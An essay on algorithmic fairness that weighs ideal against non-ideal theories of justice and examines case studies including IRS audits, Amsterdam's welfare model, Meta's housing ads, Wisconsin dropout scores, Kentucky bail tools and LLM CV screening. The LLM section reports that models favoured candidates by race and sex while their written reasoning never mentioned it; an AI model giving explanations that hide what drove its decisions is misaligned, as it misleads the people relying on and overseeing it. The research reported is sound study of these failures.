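Work on biased labels is a better answer to the critics, because deciding that cost is a bad stand-in for illness requires asking how the health system treats Black patients. The remedy in that case was to predict something other than cost. Black patients' share of the help then increased because they were sicker, without anyone having to choose a share in advance.

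*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest example of assessing fairness with incomplete data. The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses and calculated upper and lower bounds on the true gap in audit rates. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. An audit can be a considerable burden for these claimants because the IRS may freeze their refunds until the audit ends.

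The researchers used nearly 72,000 random audits to simulate other ways of choosing whom to investigate, rather than simply equalising the audit rates. Black claimants faced more audits than others when claimants were chosen by how much they had overclaimed in credits, but fewer when they were chosen by total unpaid tax. The IRS says its main programme for these claimants is designed to detect overclaimed credits. The claimants who owed the most tax tended to be hiding business income and were disproportionately not Black.

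So much of the disparity came from a decision about which kind of underpayment to pursue, and the IRS can change that decision. In the simulations, pursuing total unpaid tax found more money, but each audit cost more because checking a business's accounts takes longer than checking whether someone may claim a child. The IRS and the politicians who set its budget decide whether to pay for those audits.

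## Is an ideal of fairness still needed?

The researchers who studied the IRS's audits compared several ways of choosing whom to audit without first describing a perfectly fair tax system. Amartya Sen thinks people can usually reason about justice this way. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he criticised "transcendental" theories, which describe a perfectly just society instead of comparing the societies people could actually have. He wrote that identifying fully just arrangements is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a theory meant to guide choices between policies. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) calls this the Redundancy Claim and accepts one part of it, that identifying such arrangements is not sufficient.

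### Choosing between two imperfect models

Sen explained that an ideal is not sufficient for ranking the other options, because an option can resemble the best one in some respect without being second best. In his example, someone who likes red wine best may still prefer white to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is more like red.

A lender has the same problem when it chooses between two imperfect models.

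| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers refused, Group A | 20% | 28% |
| Good borrowers refused, Group B | 30% | 30% |
| Defaulters approved, Group A | 22% | 30% |
| Defaulters approved, Group B | 20% | 20% |

Suppose the lender's ideal is equalised odds, so both gaps between the groups should be zero. Model 1 has a gap of ten points in refusals and two points in the other measure, and Model 2 has the reverse. If the lender adds up the gaps, the models tie at 12. If it counts the gap in refusals double, Model 2 is closer to the ideal, by 14 to 22. Doubling the other gap instead reverses the result. The ideal of zero gaps does not determine which weights the lender should use. Sahlgren makes this point about models in general, which can be equally far from an ideal in different respects.

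The example also shows why the ideal is unnecessary. Both models treat Group B identically, but Model 1 makes fewer mistakes of both kinds about Group A, so we can tell it is the better model without knowing what perfectly fair lending would look like. Even a lender that cares only about gaps just needs a way to measure them, as Sahlgren points out, and can rank its models without aiming for a gap of zero.

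A defender of ideals might reply that the lender should have measured distance by counting mistakes instead of gaps, which would have put Model 1 closer to a perfect predictor. But a lender that counts mistakes can compare the two models' totals directly, without the perfect predictor. The philosopher David Wiens has made a similar objection to using ideals as benchmarks. Theorists choose an ideal by asking which arrangement best serves certain values, and they could use those values to compare imperfect arrangements without mentioning the ideal.

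Other choices are harder. Suppose Model 3 is the same as Model 1 except that it refuses 28% of good borrowers in Group A and 20% in Group B. Whether it is better than Model 1 depends on how much a refusal harms people in each group, and perhaps on what Group B is owed for past wrongs. Sen accepted that some pairs of options cannot be ranked, but the lender still has to pick one. The ideal of a lender that refuses no good borrowers doesn't help it choose either.

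### The highest mountain

Sen also compared judgements of justice to judgements about mountains. We can tell which of two mountains is taller without knowing the height of the tallest one on Earth. The philosopher A. John Simmons used the same comparison against Sen in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). In a passage that Valentini quotes, he argues that the heights of two lower peaks settle which one to climb only if both are on equally feasible paths to the highest peak. Climbers who always take the nearest upward slope may end up on a foothill and have to come down again.

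Simmons was defending Rawls, who had written in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) that non-ideal theory has no aim "until the ideal is identified, at least in outline". On this view, reformers without an ideal cannot tell which local improvements lead the wrong way.

Suppose a county can either buy a fairer risk tool for its bail hearings or run a trial in which it releases most defendants and reminds them of their court dates. The tool would do more good at first. But once judges rely on it and the county has signed a long contract, it may be harder to stop detaining people on the basis of predictions. On an invented scale, the tool is worth two points a year for ten years, or 20 points. The trial is worth one point a year for five years. If it succeeds, it leads to a system worth five points a year, and if not, it stays at one. With p as the chance of success, the trial's expected total is

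5 × 1 + 5 × [5p + (1 − p)] = 10 + 20p

The county should therefore prefer the trial if p is above one half. If it compared only the first year, it would buy the tool whatever p was, so Simmons is right that local comparisons can mislead. But the calculation does not use the score of a perfectly just bail system. The county needs to forecast where each option leads and compare the results, which is Sen's method applied over a longer period.

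Simmons could answer that ten years is an arbitrary limit, and that the system worth five points might block a still better one. That may be so, but forecasts become less reliable over longer periods. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus doubted that anyone knows enough about distant ideals to justify giving up clear improvements nearby. Karl Popper had warned that if reformers change their ultimate aim along the way, their earlier steps may lead away from the new one. On bail, people do not even agree on the aim. Some think a perfect system would never detain anyone because of a prediction, while others think it would predict very accurately.

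Simmons also argued that reformers need an ideal to know which steps are permissible. This seems less convincing. Researchers could learn a lot about detention by jailing defendants at random, and most people can see without a theory of perfectly just courts that this would be wrong. Valentini concludes that Sen is right that comparisons do not strictly require an ideal, and that Simmons is probably right that ideals should have some influence on which path reformers take. How much influence they should have probably depends on how confident reformers are about the goal and the path to it.

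### When unwillingness counts as a fact

Defenders of ideals also worry about the "realistic" assumptions of non-ideal theory. As Valentini explains, the more facts about people's actual behaviour a theory takes as given, the more it looks like an uncritical defence of the status quo.

In the example based on the model of Liu and colleagues, making 30 loans helped a disadvantaged group most, but each loan after the tenth cost the bank, on average, half of what it earns on a repaid loan. Suppose the bank's total profit equals its earnings on 1,000 repaid loans. The 20 extra loans would then cost it 1% of its profit. If its managers refuse to give up more than 0.2%, an analyst who treats this refusal as a constraint will conclude that making 14 loans is the best feasible policy. The bank can then announce that it lends as fairly as is feasible. The analysis no longer considers the other 16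 people, although only the managers' unwillingness keeps them from getting loans.

Asking what the bank would do if it met all its obligations would keep an analyst from overlooking these 16 people, assuming the bank owes them anything. This question applies Rawls's assumption of strict compliance to a single firm. It is useful here because it separates what the bank is unable to do from what it is unwilling to do.

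The objection is weaker against limits that nobody chose. When base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, the metrics conflict no matter how generous the lender is. For limits that someone did choose, an analyst could record who imposed each one and repeat the comparison without it. Sahlgren similarly recommends assessing interventions under several sets of assumptions, some more ideal than others. An analyst who relied only on the ideal ones would face Mills's complaint that theorists who assume good behaviour tend to leave out oppression.

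### Ideals and the design of institutions

Alan Hamlin and Zofia Stemplowska argued in *Theory, Ideal Theory and the Theory of Ideals* (2012) that this debate often confuses two activities. The theory of ideals explains what values such as equality and liberty are and how they relate to each other. The theory of institutional design works out how to put values into practice through laws, organisations and procedures. Critics who call a theory impractical usually have institutional design in mind, because it makes little sense to call a value impractical. Hamlin and Stemplowska also thought that no sharp line separates ideal from non-ideal theories of design, because theories differ by degree, for example in how much compliance they assume and how many facts they take into account.

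Sahlgren applies this to machine learning. He uses "algorithmic fairness" only for the theory of ideals and "fair machine learning" for the design of systems that realise them. Hedden's argument that unequal error rates need not wrong anyone is therefore algorithmic fairness, while the method Hardt and colleagues used to find the probabilities for a lottery is fair machine learning. Most standard methods are near the ideal end of fair machine learning, because they treat a model in isolation and often assume that the data are accurate and that officials use the predictions properly.

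Sahlgren defends this isolation as a way of controlling for complications, and compares it to the use of frictionless surfaces in physics. The impossibility theorems are a good example. Kleinberg and colleagues could prove that certain fairness conditions conflict because they considered only a risk tool's scores and the outcomes, and left out judges, prisons and everything else.

Work on fairness also differs in which complications it leaves out.

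| Work | Other decision-makers | Causes of the gap | Effects of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardt and colleagues' lottery | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| Liu and colleagues' bank | Ignored | Ignored | Changes in credit scores |
| Dai and colleagues' job market | Some comply and some do not | Left open | Applicants may change where they apply |
| The imaginary benefits office | Includes a licensing board | Investigated | Checked after a year |

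Dai and colleagues dropped the assumption of strict compliance but still measured success by parity between groups. Sahlgren concludes that the ideal and non-ideal approaches lie on a continuum and complement each other because they answer different questions.

He agrees with Fazelpour and Lipton that metrics and debiasing methods from the ideal end often cannot be applied directly in unjust conditions, and that decision-makers then need help with causes, trade-offs and other people's failures to comply. But he denies that all research on fairness has the purpose they gave it, producing just allocations in an unjust world. Some researchers are only trying to explain what fairness in prediction is.

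Sahlgren also denies that idealisation is to blame for some of the faults they found. Metrics are often vague, and they leave out structural and non-comparative injustice, but a non-ideal theory could have the same faults. The job-market simulation supports him, because its measure of progress would not change if every employer judged applicants by something irrelevant to the work. He therefore thinks the field needs "more and better theory", both ideal and non-ideal.

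His point about purposes is a weaker reply. Fazelpour and Lipton criticised methods that researchers offer to lenders, courts and employers, and a method offered as a remedy has to work where people use it. The two kinds of work also complement each other only if somebody combines them. A lender that does nothing more than buy software for equalising error rates gets no benefit from research on what causes the gap.

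The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Fazelpour and Lipton say that a decision-maker needs a basis for choosing between gaps "in addition to an ideal". They also write that normative guidance requires identifying "not only what would constitute a just world" but also which decisions are just in the actual one. So they accept Sen's claim that ideals are not sufficient, but these passages do not commit them to his claim that ideals are unnecessary.

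### Rawlsian proposals for AI

The best-known attempt to apply Rawls's ideals directly to AI is Iason Gabriel's *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Michelson and others doubt that principles for the basic structure of society can govern a particular algorithm. Gabriel argues that the basic structure now consists partly of sociotechnical systems, meaning technologies together with the people and institutions that use them, and that AI increasingly shapes how these systems work. He thinks Rawlsian principles apply to AI where it has this role. Such AI systems should be open to public justification, support citizens' rights and produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst off.

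This answer is plausible for courts and welfare agencies, which any account of the basic structure would include. It is less clearly plausible for a single lender, whose model matters to the basic structure mainly as part of the credit system.

The priority for the worst off comes from Rawls's difference principle, which permits economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. Some proposals for fair algorithms apply this principle to each decision separately. In *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle* (2024), Ulrik Franke objects that satisfying the principle in every separate setting does not guarantee that society as a whole satisfies it. For example, a bank might offer cheaper loans to its poorest applicants and pay for them by raising the fees on basic accounts. If many account holders are too poor to apply for a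 loan, the bank has helped the worst-off people in its data by charging higher fees to people who are even worse off.

Franke's objection affects Gabriel less than it affects someone who builds the difference principle into a loan model, because Gabriel starts from institutions. But to find out what the principle requires of her model, an engineer who accepts Gabriel's theory would still have to know how the rest of the credit system affects the poor.

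Gabriel also worked with Laura Weidinger and others on *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (2023), which tested another of Rawls's ideas, that people would choose fair principles behind a "veil of ignorance", where they did not know their own place in society. In five studies, 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group in a harvesting game, where some players had better positions than others. Participants who did not know their own position were more likely than those who did to want the assistant to help the worst-off player. They were also more likely to stick with their choice after learning how it would affect them.

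This suggests that the veil can produce principles that people will stand by in practice, at least when the stakes are small. But the worst-off players in the game were in that position by chance, not because anyone had discriminated against them. A principle chosen in such a game gives priority to need, and someone who thinks Group B is also owed repair for past wrongs would have to argue for that separately.

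### The standards behind a complaint

Non-ideal theorists, who say they begin with injustices, still need a reason for calling something an injustice. For example, when Fazelpour and Lipton object to an employer whose appraisals depend on height, they assume that appraisals should depend only on what matters for the job. Similarly, anyone who objects to the judge who refuses everyone parole assumes that each defendant is owed a decision on the facts of the case. These assumptions are ideals in Hamlin and Stemplowska's sense, although neither describes a perfectly just society.

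An example from Michelson shows what such a limited ideal can do. He discusses algorithmic collusion, in which sellers' pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high without any human agreement to do so. Higher prices harm all buyers, so a comparison between groups can miss the problem. He proposes to use a measure from economics instead:

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π is the firms' average profit, πᴺ is what they would earn in a competitive market, and πᴹ is what they would earn if they colluded fully. A value of 0 means full competition, and 1 means the firms do as well as a monopoly.

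Suppose competitive profit is 10 and monopoly profit is 30. An algorithm that earns 25 has a Δ of 0.75, and one that earns 20 has a Δ of 0.5. A regulator choosing between them needs only the two profits, as Sen would expect. But without the competitive benchmark, the regulator could not tell whether a profit of 20 was too high, or whether collusion was worse in this market than in another. The benchmark is an ideal, since it comes from a theoretical model of competition, but a narrow one. Δ would be 0 at competitive prices even if poor people could not afford essential goods.

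Michelson thinks researchers should work with limited standards like this one. They should first specify the area of social life they are studying, then list the harms that could occur there and tie each metric to a particular harm. For example, sorting CVs may raise questions of racial bias, while setting a different price for each customer also raises questions of privacy. Fazelpour and Lipton saw the impossibility theorems as confirmation that the world is not ideal, but Michelson thinks the theorems reflect a conflict between values that no formula can settle. If he is right, there may be no single perfectly fair model for engineers to aim at, even in theory.

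He admits that he has no systematic way to list the harms, so unstated ideals can again influence which ones are included. A researcher who has never thought of high prices as an injustice will leave them off the list. She can reduce this risk by stating her standards and asking the people affected what is missing. Sahlgren similarly holds that every non-ideal approach needs at least a partial theory of justice or injustice.

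A partial theory is enough when a practice violates a standard that nearly everyone shares, as with the judge who ignores the facts. It may not be enough when theories of justice disagree. Suppose a lender has two applicants with the same income and lends only to the one whose inherited savings make her a safer borrower. The lender has considered only what is relevant to repayment. Rawls wanted to limit how far the luck of birth affects people's prospects, so he might have considered the background inequality unjust. The libertarian Robert Nozick thought people were entitled to whatever they received through just transfers, including gifts, so he would have seen no injustice. The lender's narrow standard of relevance cannot settle this dispute.

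But if the other applicant has no savings because the law once barred his grandparents from buying a house, the two philosophers would disagree less. Nozick also believed that past injustices in how people acquired their property should be rectified. Both could agree that someone had wronged the family, while still disagreeing about what a just distribution of wealth would be and whether the lender should be the one to make amends.

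## What has happened when fairness methods met real conditions?

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began building a model to detect faulty welfare applications, and its officials did much of what Michelson recommends. They tied their fairness metric to a particular harm and asked the people affected what the officials had missed. Four years later the city stopped the project because the model was again biased, but against different groups than before.

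### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted the model, called Smart Check, to replace caseworkers in the first screening of welfare applications. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, to calculate a risk score. Anyone who scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reports a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review, found that more than half of such investigations uncover no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and to find errors in a larger share of those investigations.

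Amsterdam also had to decide what counted as fair. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
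| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the last measure and harder on non-Dutch applicants by the others. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because needless investigations do harm and it wanted to spread that harm evenly.

This was a sensible way to choose a metric, but two groups can score equally on it while applicants with correct applications are more likely to be investigated in one group than in the other. The table implies that about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had correct applications. If the city had wrongly flagged exactly 15% of all applicants in each group, the chance of being investigated despite a correct application would have been 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch applicants.

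The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts rechecked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found the opposite bias. They wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

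Analysts then reweighted the training data from 3,400 past investigations. Among applicants who had deserved an investigation, they gave non-Western nationals less weight and Western nationals more. Among those who had not, they did the reverse. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups. But it widened the gap between them in the share of flagged people who had done nothing wrong. It also widened the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not looked for. The city stated in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

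In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. The model also sent more people to investigators than the city had intended, and it was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. In November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

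The pilot produced too many investigations because the model greatly overestimated how many applications were faulty. More than half of its training cases had deserved an investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold for flagging applications would have helped. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Chance may have played a part because the pilot was small, and the city admitted that its staff had used subjective judgement to label the training cases. Lighthouse Reports had to rely on totals because the city could not share individual records, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. The two published accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, so it is unclear how the model compared with the caseworkers.

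A council of benefit recipients and advocates had asked the city to drop the project in March 2022. They thought it disproportionate to score every applicant when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables in response to their comments, but continued the project. Members of the council wanted officials to deal with the cost of living, the constant paperwork and the distrust that claimants faced. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Better error rates would not have answered these objections, which concerned the model's purpose.

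After the pilot stopped, caseworkers went back to screening applications with the biases the city had measured, so the process was still unfair. By June 2025 the city had postponed a promised report on those biases several times. Groot Wassink said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Someone who judges a model against the available alternatives would also have asked whether it was more biased than the caseworkers, and the pilot did not settle that.

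### Housing advertisements on Meta

Amsterdam corrected its model once, using old data. Meta measures disparities in the delivery of housing ads while the ads are running, and its method has delivered much more of what was promised than Amsterdam's has.

When a landlord advertises on Facebook, Meta's algorithm chooses which members of the target audience see the ad. Earlier research had found that the algorithm could skew delivery by race and sex even when the advertiser targeted everyone. In 2022, to settle a case with the US Department of Justice, Meta agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe the settlement and report the first independent test of the system.

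The settlement defines variance as

½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

where the sum covers each group. The delivery ratio is a group's share of the impressions of one advertisement, an impression being one showing to one user. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all advertising impressions that the target audience received in the past 30 days. If women received 50% of those impressions but 60% of the impressions of a flat advertisement, the variance is 10%, and Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men to remove it. For advertisements with at least 1,000 impressions, Meta must keep the variance by sex within 10% for 91.7% of them, and the variance by estimated race within 10% for 81%.

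Meta does this by changing bids. Advertisements compete in an auction for each chance to appear, and the one with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score

Suppose the bid for an ad for a flat is 10, the chance of a response is 5% and the quality score is 0.2, so the ad's total is 10 × 5% + 0.2 = 0.7. A rival ad with a total of 0.75 would win. If the ad for the flat has reached too few Black users, the system might raise its bid to 12 when showing it to a user is likely to help correct the imbalance. Its total would then be 0.8, and it would win.

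Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, spending $20 on each copy. They switched Meta's system on for one copy in each pair by declaring it a housing advertisement. To avoid breaking Meta's rules, they used advertisements that weren't for housing, including ones for golf, a hair product, universities and insurance. In all 18 pairs used to measure racial variance, it was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. In 15 of those pairs, the system brought it below 5%. Variance by sex was mostly below 5% even without the system.

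The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the advertisements that used the system. This may make the system look somewhat better than it is. Still, the system showed advertisements for golf and for a hair product associated with Black women to audiences with a similar racial mix, which the ordinary algorithm did not do.

The system that brought this improvement also reduced the number of people each advertisement reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, fewer people in both groups saw the advertisement, which is levelling down. The settlement allows this because it sets no minimum for the number of people reached. Under its formula, an algorithm that showed an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman could have zero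 variance.

The settlement also counts every advertisement equally, whatever its size. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements on Meta, the largest 19% received 79% of the impressions. If housing advertisements follow the same pattern, Meta could meet its 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. Imana and colleagues do not show that Meta does this. The external reviewer, whom Meta pays, would also struggle to detect other problems, because it works from Meta's own totals and receives no information about costs.

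Parity was possible without the loss of reach. When Imana and colleagues divided the $20 equally between four campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, they generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and at a lower cost. Many advertisers could not do this because they do not know their audience's race, but Meta could do it for them using the estimates of race it already makes.

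Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, which the settlement's targets do not cover. When Imana and colleagues declared the advertisement for the hair product as a housing advertisement, about 43% of its audience was Black. When they declared it as a job or credit advertisement, the share was 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% without the system. They tested this with only one product and three audiences, but the result suggests that the legal targets mattered at least as much as the software.

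None of these tests shows whether anyone found a better home. A Black family might see a housing advertisement but be unable to afford the deposit, or the landlord might turn them away.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System that used more than 40 characteristics of middle-school pupils to estimate their chances of finishing high school on time. It labelled each pupil's risk low, moderate or high, and advised schools to prioritize the roughly 11% labelled high risk. But as Liu and colleagues note in their work on prediction and intervention, the state did not prescribe how schools should act on the scores, and it collected no systematic data on what they did.

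Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, followed about 215,000 pupils. The risk labels predicted on-time graduation quite well. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and under 70% of those labelled high-risk.

A Wisconsin study estimated whether labelling pupils as high risk helped them by comparing pupils just on either side of the cut-off. These pupils were almost alike apart from the label, so it probably explains any difference in their results. The graduation rate was about five percentage points higher on the high-risk side, which is roughly the gap between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles for graduation. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 12 points, so the label may have helped a great deal or not at all. The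 estimate comes from 1,888 pupils near the cut-off and may not apply to those at much higher risk.

The scores also had a racial bias that would have been easy to misread from accuracy alone. They were more accurate for non-white pupils than for white pupils, but they understated everyone's chances of graduating, and white pupils' chances most. Among pupils with an actual 80% chance, a white pupil typically had a score of about 35% and a non-white pupil about 60%. A school that helped pupils with the lowest scores first would therefore have helped the white pupil before the non-white pupil.

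Some former pupils objected to the labels themselves. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), Kennise Perry, who had attended schools in Milwaukee, said that listing children as high risk meant "you're not even giving them a chance". The label could help a pupil if it brought tutoring, or do harm if it only lowered teachers' expectations. Without records of how schools responded, nobody can tell whether wrongly labelling pupils as high risk did more harm than wrongly leaving them off the list.

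Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state needed a score for each pupil. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as class sizes and local incomes, and tested both on about 40,000 pupils. Of the 11% of pupils whom the full model ranked at highest risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% for the school-based model.

Each list contains about 4,400 pupils. Without extra help, about 1,720 of those on the full model's list would not graduate on time, compared with 1,410 on the other list. If a programme raised every pupil's chance by five points, it would produce 220 more graduates with either list, so the individual scores would have added nothing. Perdomo and colleagues made roughly this argument, which assumes that the programme works equally well for everyone who is not already almost certain to graduate. If the programme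 instead enabled one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise have failed to graduate on time to do so, it would produce about 215 more graduates with the full model's list and 175 with the other. The Wisconsin data do not show which assumption is closer to the truth.

A pupil's school predicts so well whether they will graduate in Wisconsin because the state's districts are highly segregated. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of the pupils who leave without a diploma. More than two thirds of the pupils in those five schools are Black or Hispanic, and over 90% qualify for free or reduced-price lunch. With a list of schools, the state can also consider remedies, such as smaller classes, that individual scores would not suggest. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach was "much more actionable".

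A school-based list passes over pupils who are struggling in good schools. In the test, about 10% of pupils had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the full model, but the school-based model did not label them high-risk. Perdomo and colleagues think good schools usually have more staff time for these pupils. They also warn against applying their results to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

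### Kentucky's judges

In 2011 Kentucky made a risk score compulsory in bail decisions, hoping to reduce its jail population. Its instructions to officials were clearer than Wisconsin's. By default, defendants with a low or moderate score were to be released without financial bail, but judges could overrule this, and many did.

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the default. The rate rose by only four points, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it had fallen below its old level. The median judge released only 37% of these defendants without financial bail, but some judges did so in more than 70% of cases and others almost never. The results were similar in Virginia, which introduced a risk score to keep the least dangerous non-violent offenders out of prison. Judges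 there had diverted 34% of these offenders to a lighter sentence before the change, and they diverted 33% after it.

Stevenson and Doleac suspect that elections are part of the reason. Voters may punish a judge when someone the judge released commits a crime, but they seldom notice when a judge jails someone harmless. This gives judges an incentive to jail people, which a more accurate score would not change.

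In separate research on Kentucky, Stevenson traced the racial gap in release after the reform to differences between counties in how judges responded. In an invented example of how this can happen, one county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and another has 500 of each. Judges in both counties release 60% of each group. After a reform, judges in the first county release 70% of each group, while judges in the second change nothing. The combined release rate is then about 66% for white defendants and 62% for Black defendants, although every judge treats the two groups alike.

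Other evidence points to unequal treatment by judges. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* reports that a 2019 study found Kentucky judges more likely to ignore a recommendation of release when a defendant with a moderate score was Black than when the defendant was white. Selbst and colleagues feared this outcome when they described the framing trap. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* describes release practices that differ vastly between counties.

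Both explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies. The state could reduce the differences between counties by limiting judges' discretion or by finding out why some courts ignored the reform. To address unequal treatment, someone would have to review individual judges' decisions to overrule the score. A parity test of the score would detect neither problem, because both arise after the judge has read the score.

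### Language models as recruiters

Employers have begun to use large language models to screen CVs, and a common safeguard is to instruct the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions work. They gave models real CVs, changing only the details that suggested a candidate's race and sex, and asked whether to offer an interview. The commercial models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The open models, whose internals anyone can inspect and alter, were Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3.

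With a simple prompt, the instructions kept the difference between the open models' interview rates for Black and white candidates below about two percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as a location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page. With the same instructions, the three commercial models now favoured Black candidates by six to nine points, and Mistral Small did so by 11. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The bias persisted when Karvonen and Marks removed the phrases about diversity from Meta's description.

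Small changes to the task had unpredictable effects. The racial gap in the commercial models disappeared when they had to write out their reasoning before answering, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned either.

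Deleting names would not be enough, because the models also responded to membership of an alumni group from a historically Black college. Karvonen and Marks therefore changed the open models' internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. By comparing average activations for, say, Black and white candidates, researchers can find a direction u along which the two differ. They then replace each activation v with

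v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u is the position of v along that direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If Black candidates average 1 along the direction and white candidates average 3, every candidate moves to 2, and the rest of the activation stays the same. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and sex at every layer of the model. The gap in interview rates fell below 2.5 points in every test and was usually under one. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

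This parity method worked by its own standard, even on real CVs, although the researchers had found the directions using invented examples. But most of the prompts lacked a detailed job description, and the tests covered only two races and two sexes and involved no actual hiring. All the models tested have since been replaced by newer ones, which may have different biases. An employer that uses a closed model cannot make the change itself and would have to ask the supplier.

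Nobody had chosen the preference for Black candidates or given a reason for it, though someone who favours reparation might welcome it. Rewording the prompt could remove the preference, and a rejected candidate could not learn of it from the model's explanation.

### When models should treat groups differently

Making a model ignore race and sex is reasonable when the model screens CVs, but can be a mistake in other uses. Suppose a shop bans its staff from wearing headwear, and a manager asks a language model whether she can tell an applicant to remove a baseball cap or a hijab. American law requires employers to make reasonable allowances for religious practice, so a model that treats all groups alike will get one of the two cases wrong.

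Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, call the ability to draw such distinctions "difference awareness" and give examples of models that lacked it. Anthropic's Claude answered that military fitness requirements were the same for men and women, and Google's Gemini recommended the English actor Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China.

The study found a likely contributor to these mistakes in the tests that developers use. Of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models, 32 rewarded treating groups alike, so a developer who relied on those 32 would have no reason to notice the mistakes. Anderson's objection to colour-blindness therefore applies more directly to these benchmarks than to most fairness metrics, which at least record group membership.

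Wang and colleagues wrote eight new benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. In half of the questions the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it does not. A model's difference awareness is the share of the first half that it answers correctly:

difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)

Here A is the number of correct answers, B is the number that pick the wrong group, and C is the number that treat the groups alike. A model with A = 600, B = 50 and C = 350 scores 0.6, and guessing would score about 0.33. Because a model could score well by always naming a group, a companion measure called contextual awareness measures whether it distinguishes between groups only when it should.

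Wang and colleagues tested ten models and found that difference awareness was separate from what existing benchmarks measure, and that more capable models did not necessarily have it. Existing methods of reducing bias, including prompts that ask a model to correct its own prejudices, could make difference awareness worse.

Four of the benchmarks concern facts, such as the law or the religious makeup of countries. The other four depend on values. In one of these, the correct answer is that there should be a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts, which opponents of affirmative action would reject. A low score on the factual benchmarks is therefore much stronger evidence of a fault than a low score on the others. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some benchmarks depend on values and advise users to choose the ones that suit their purpose instead of averaging all eight.

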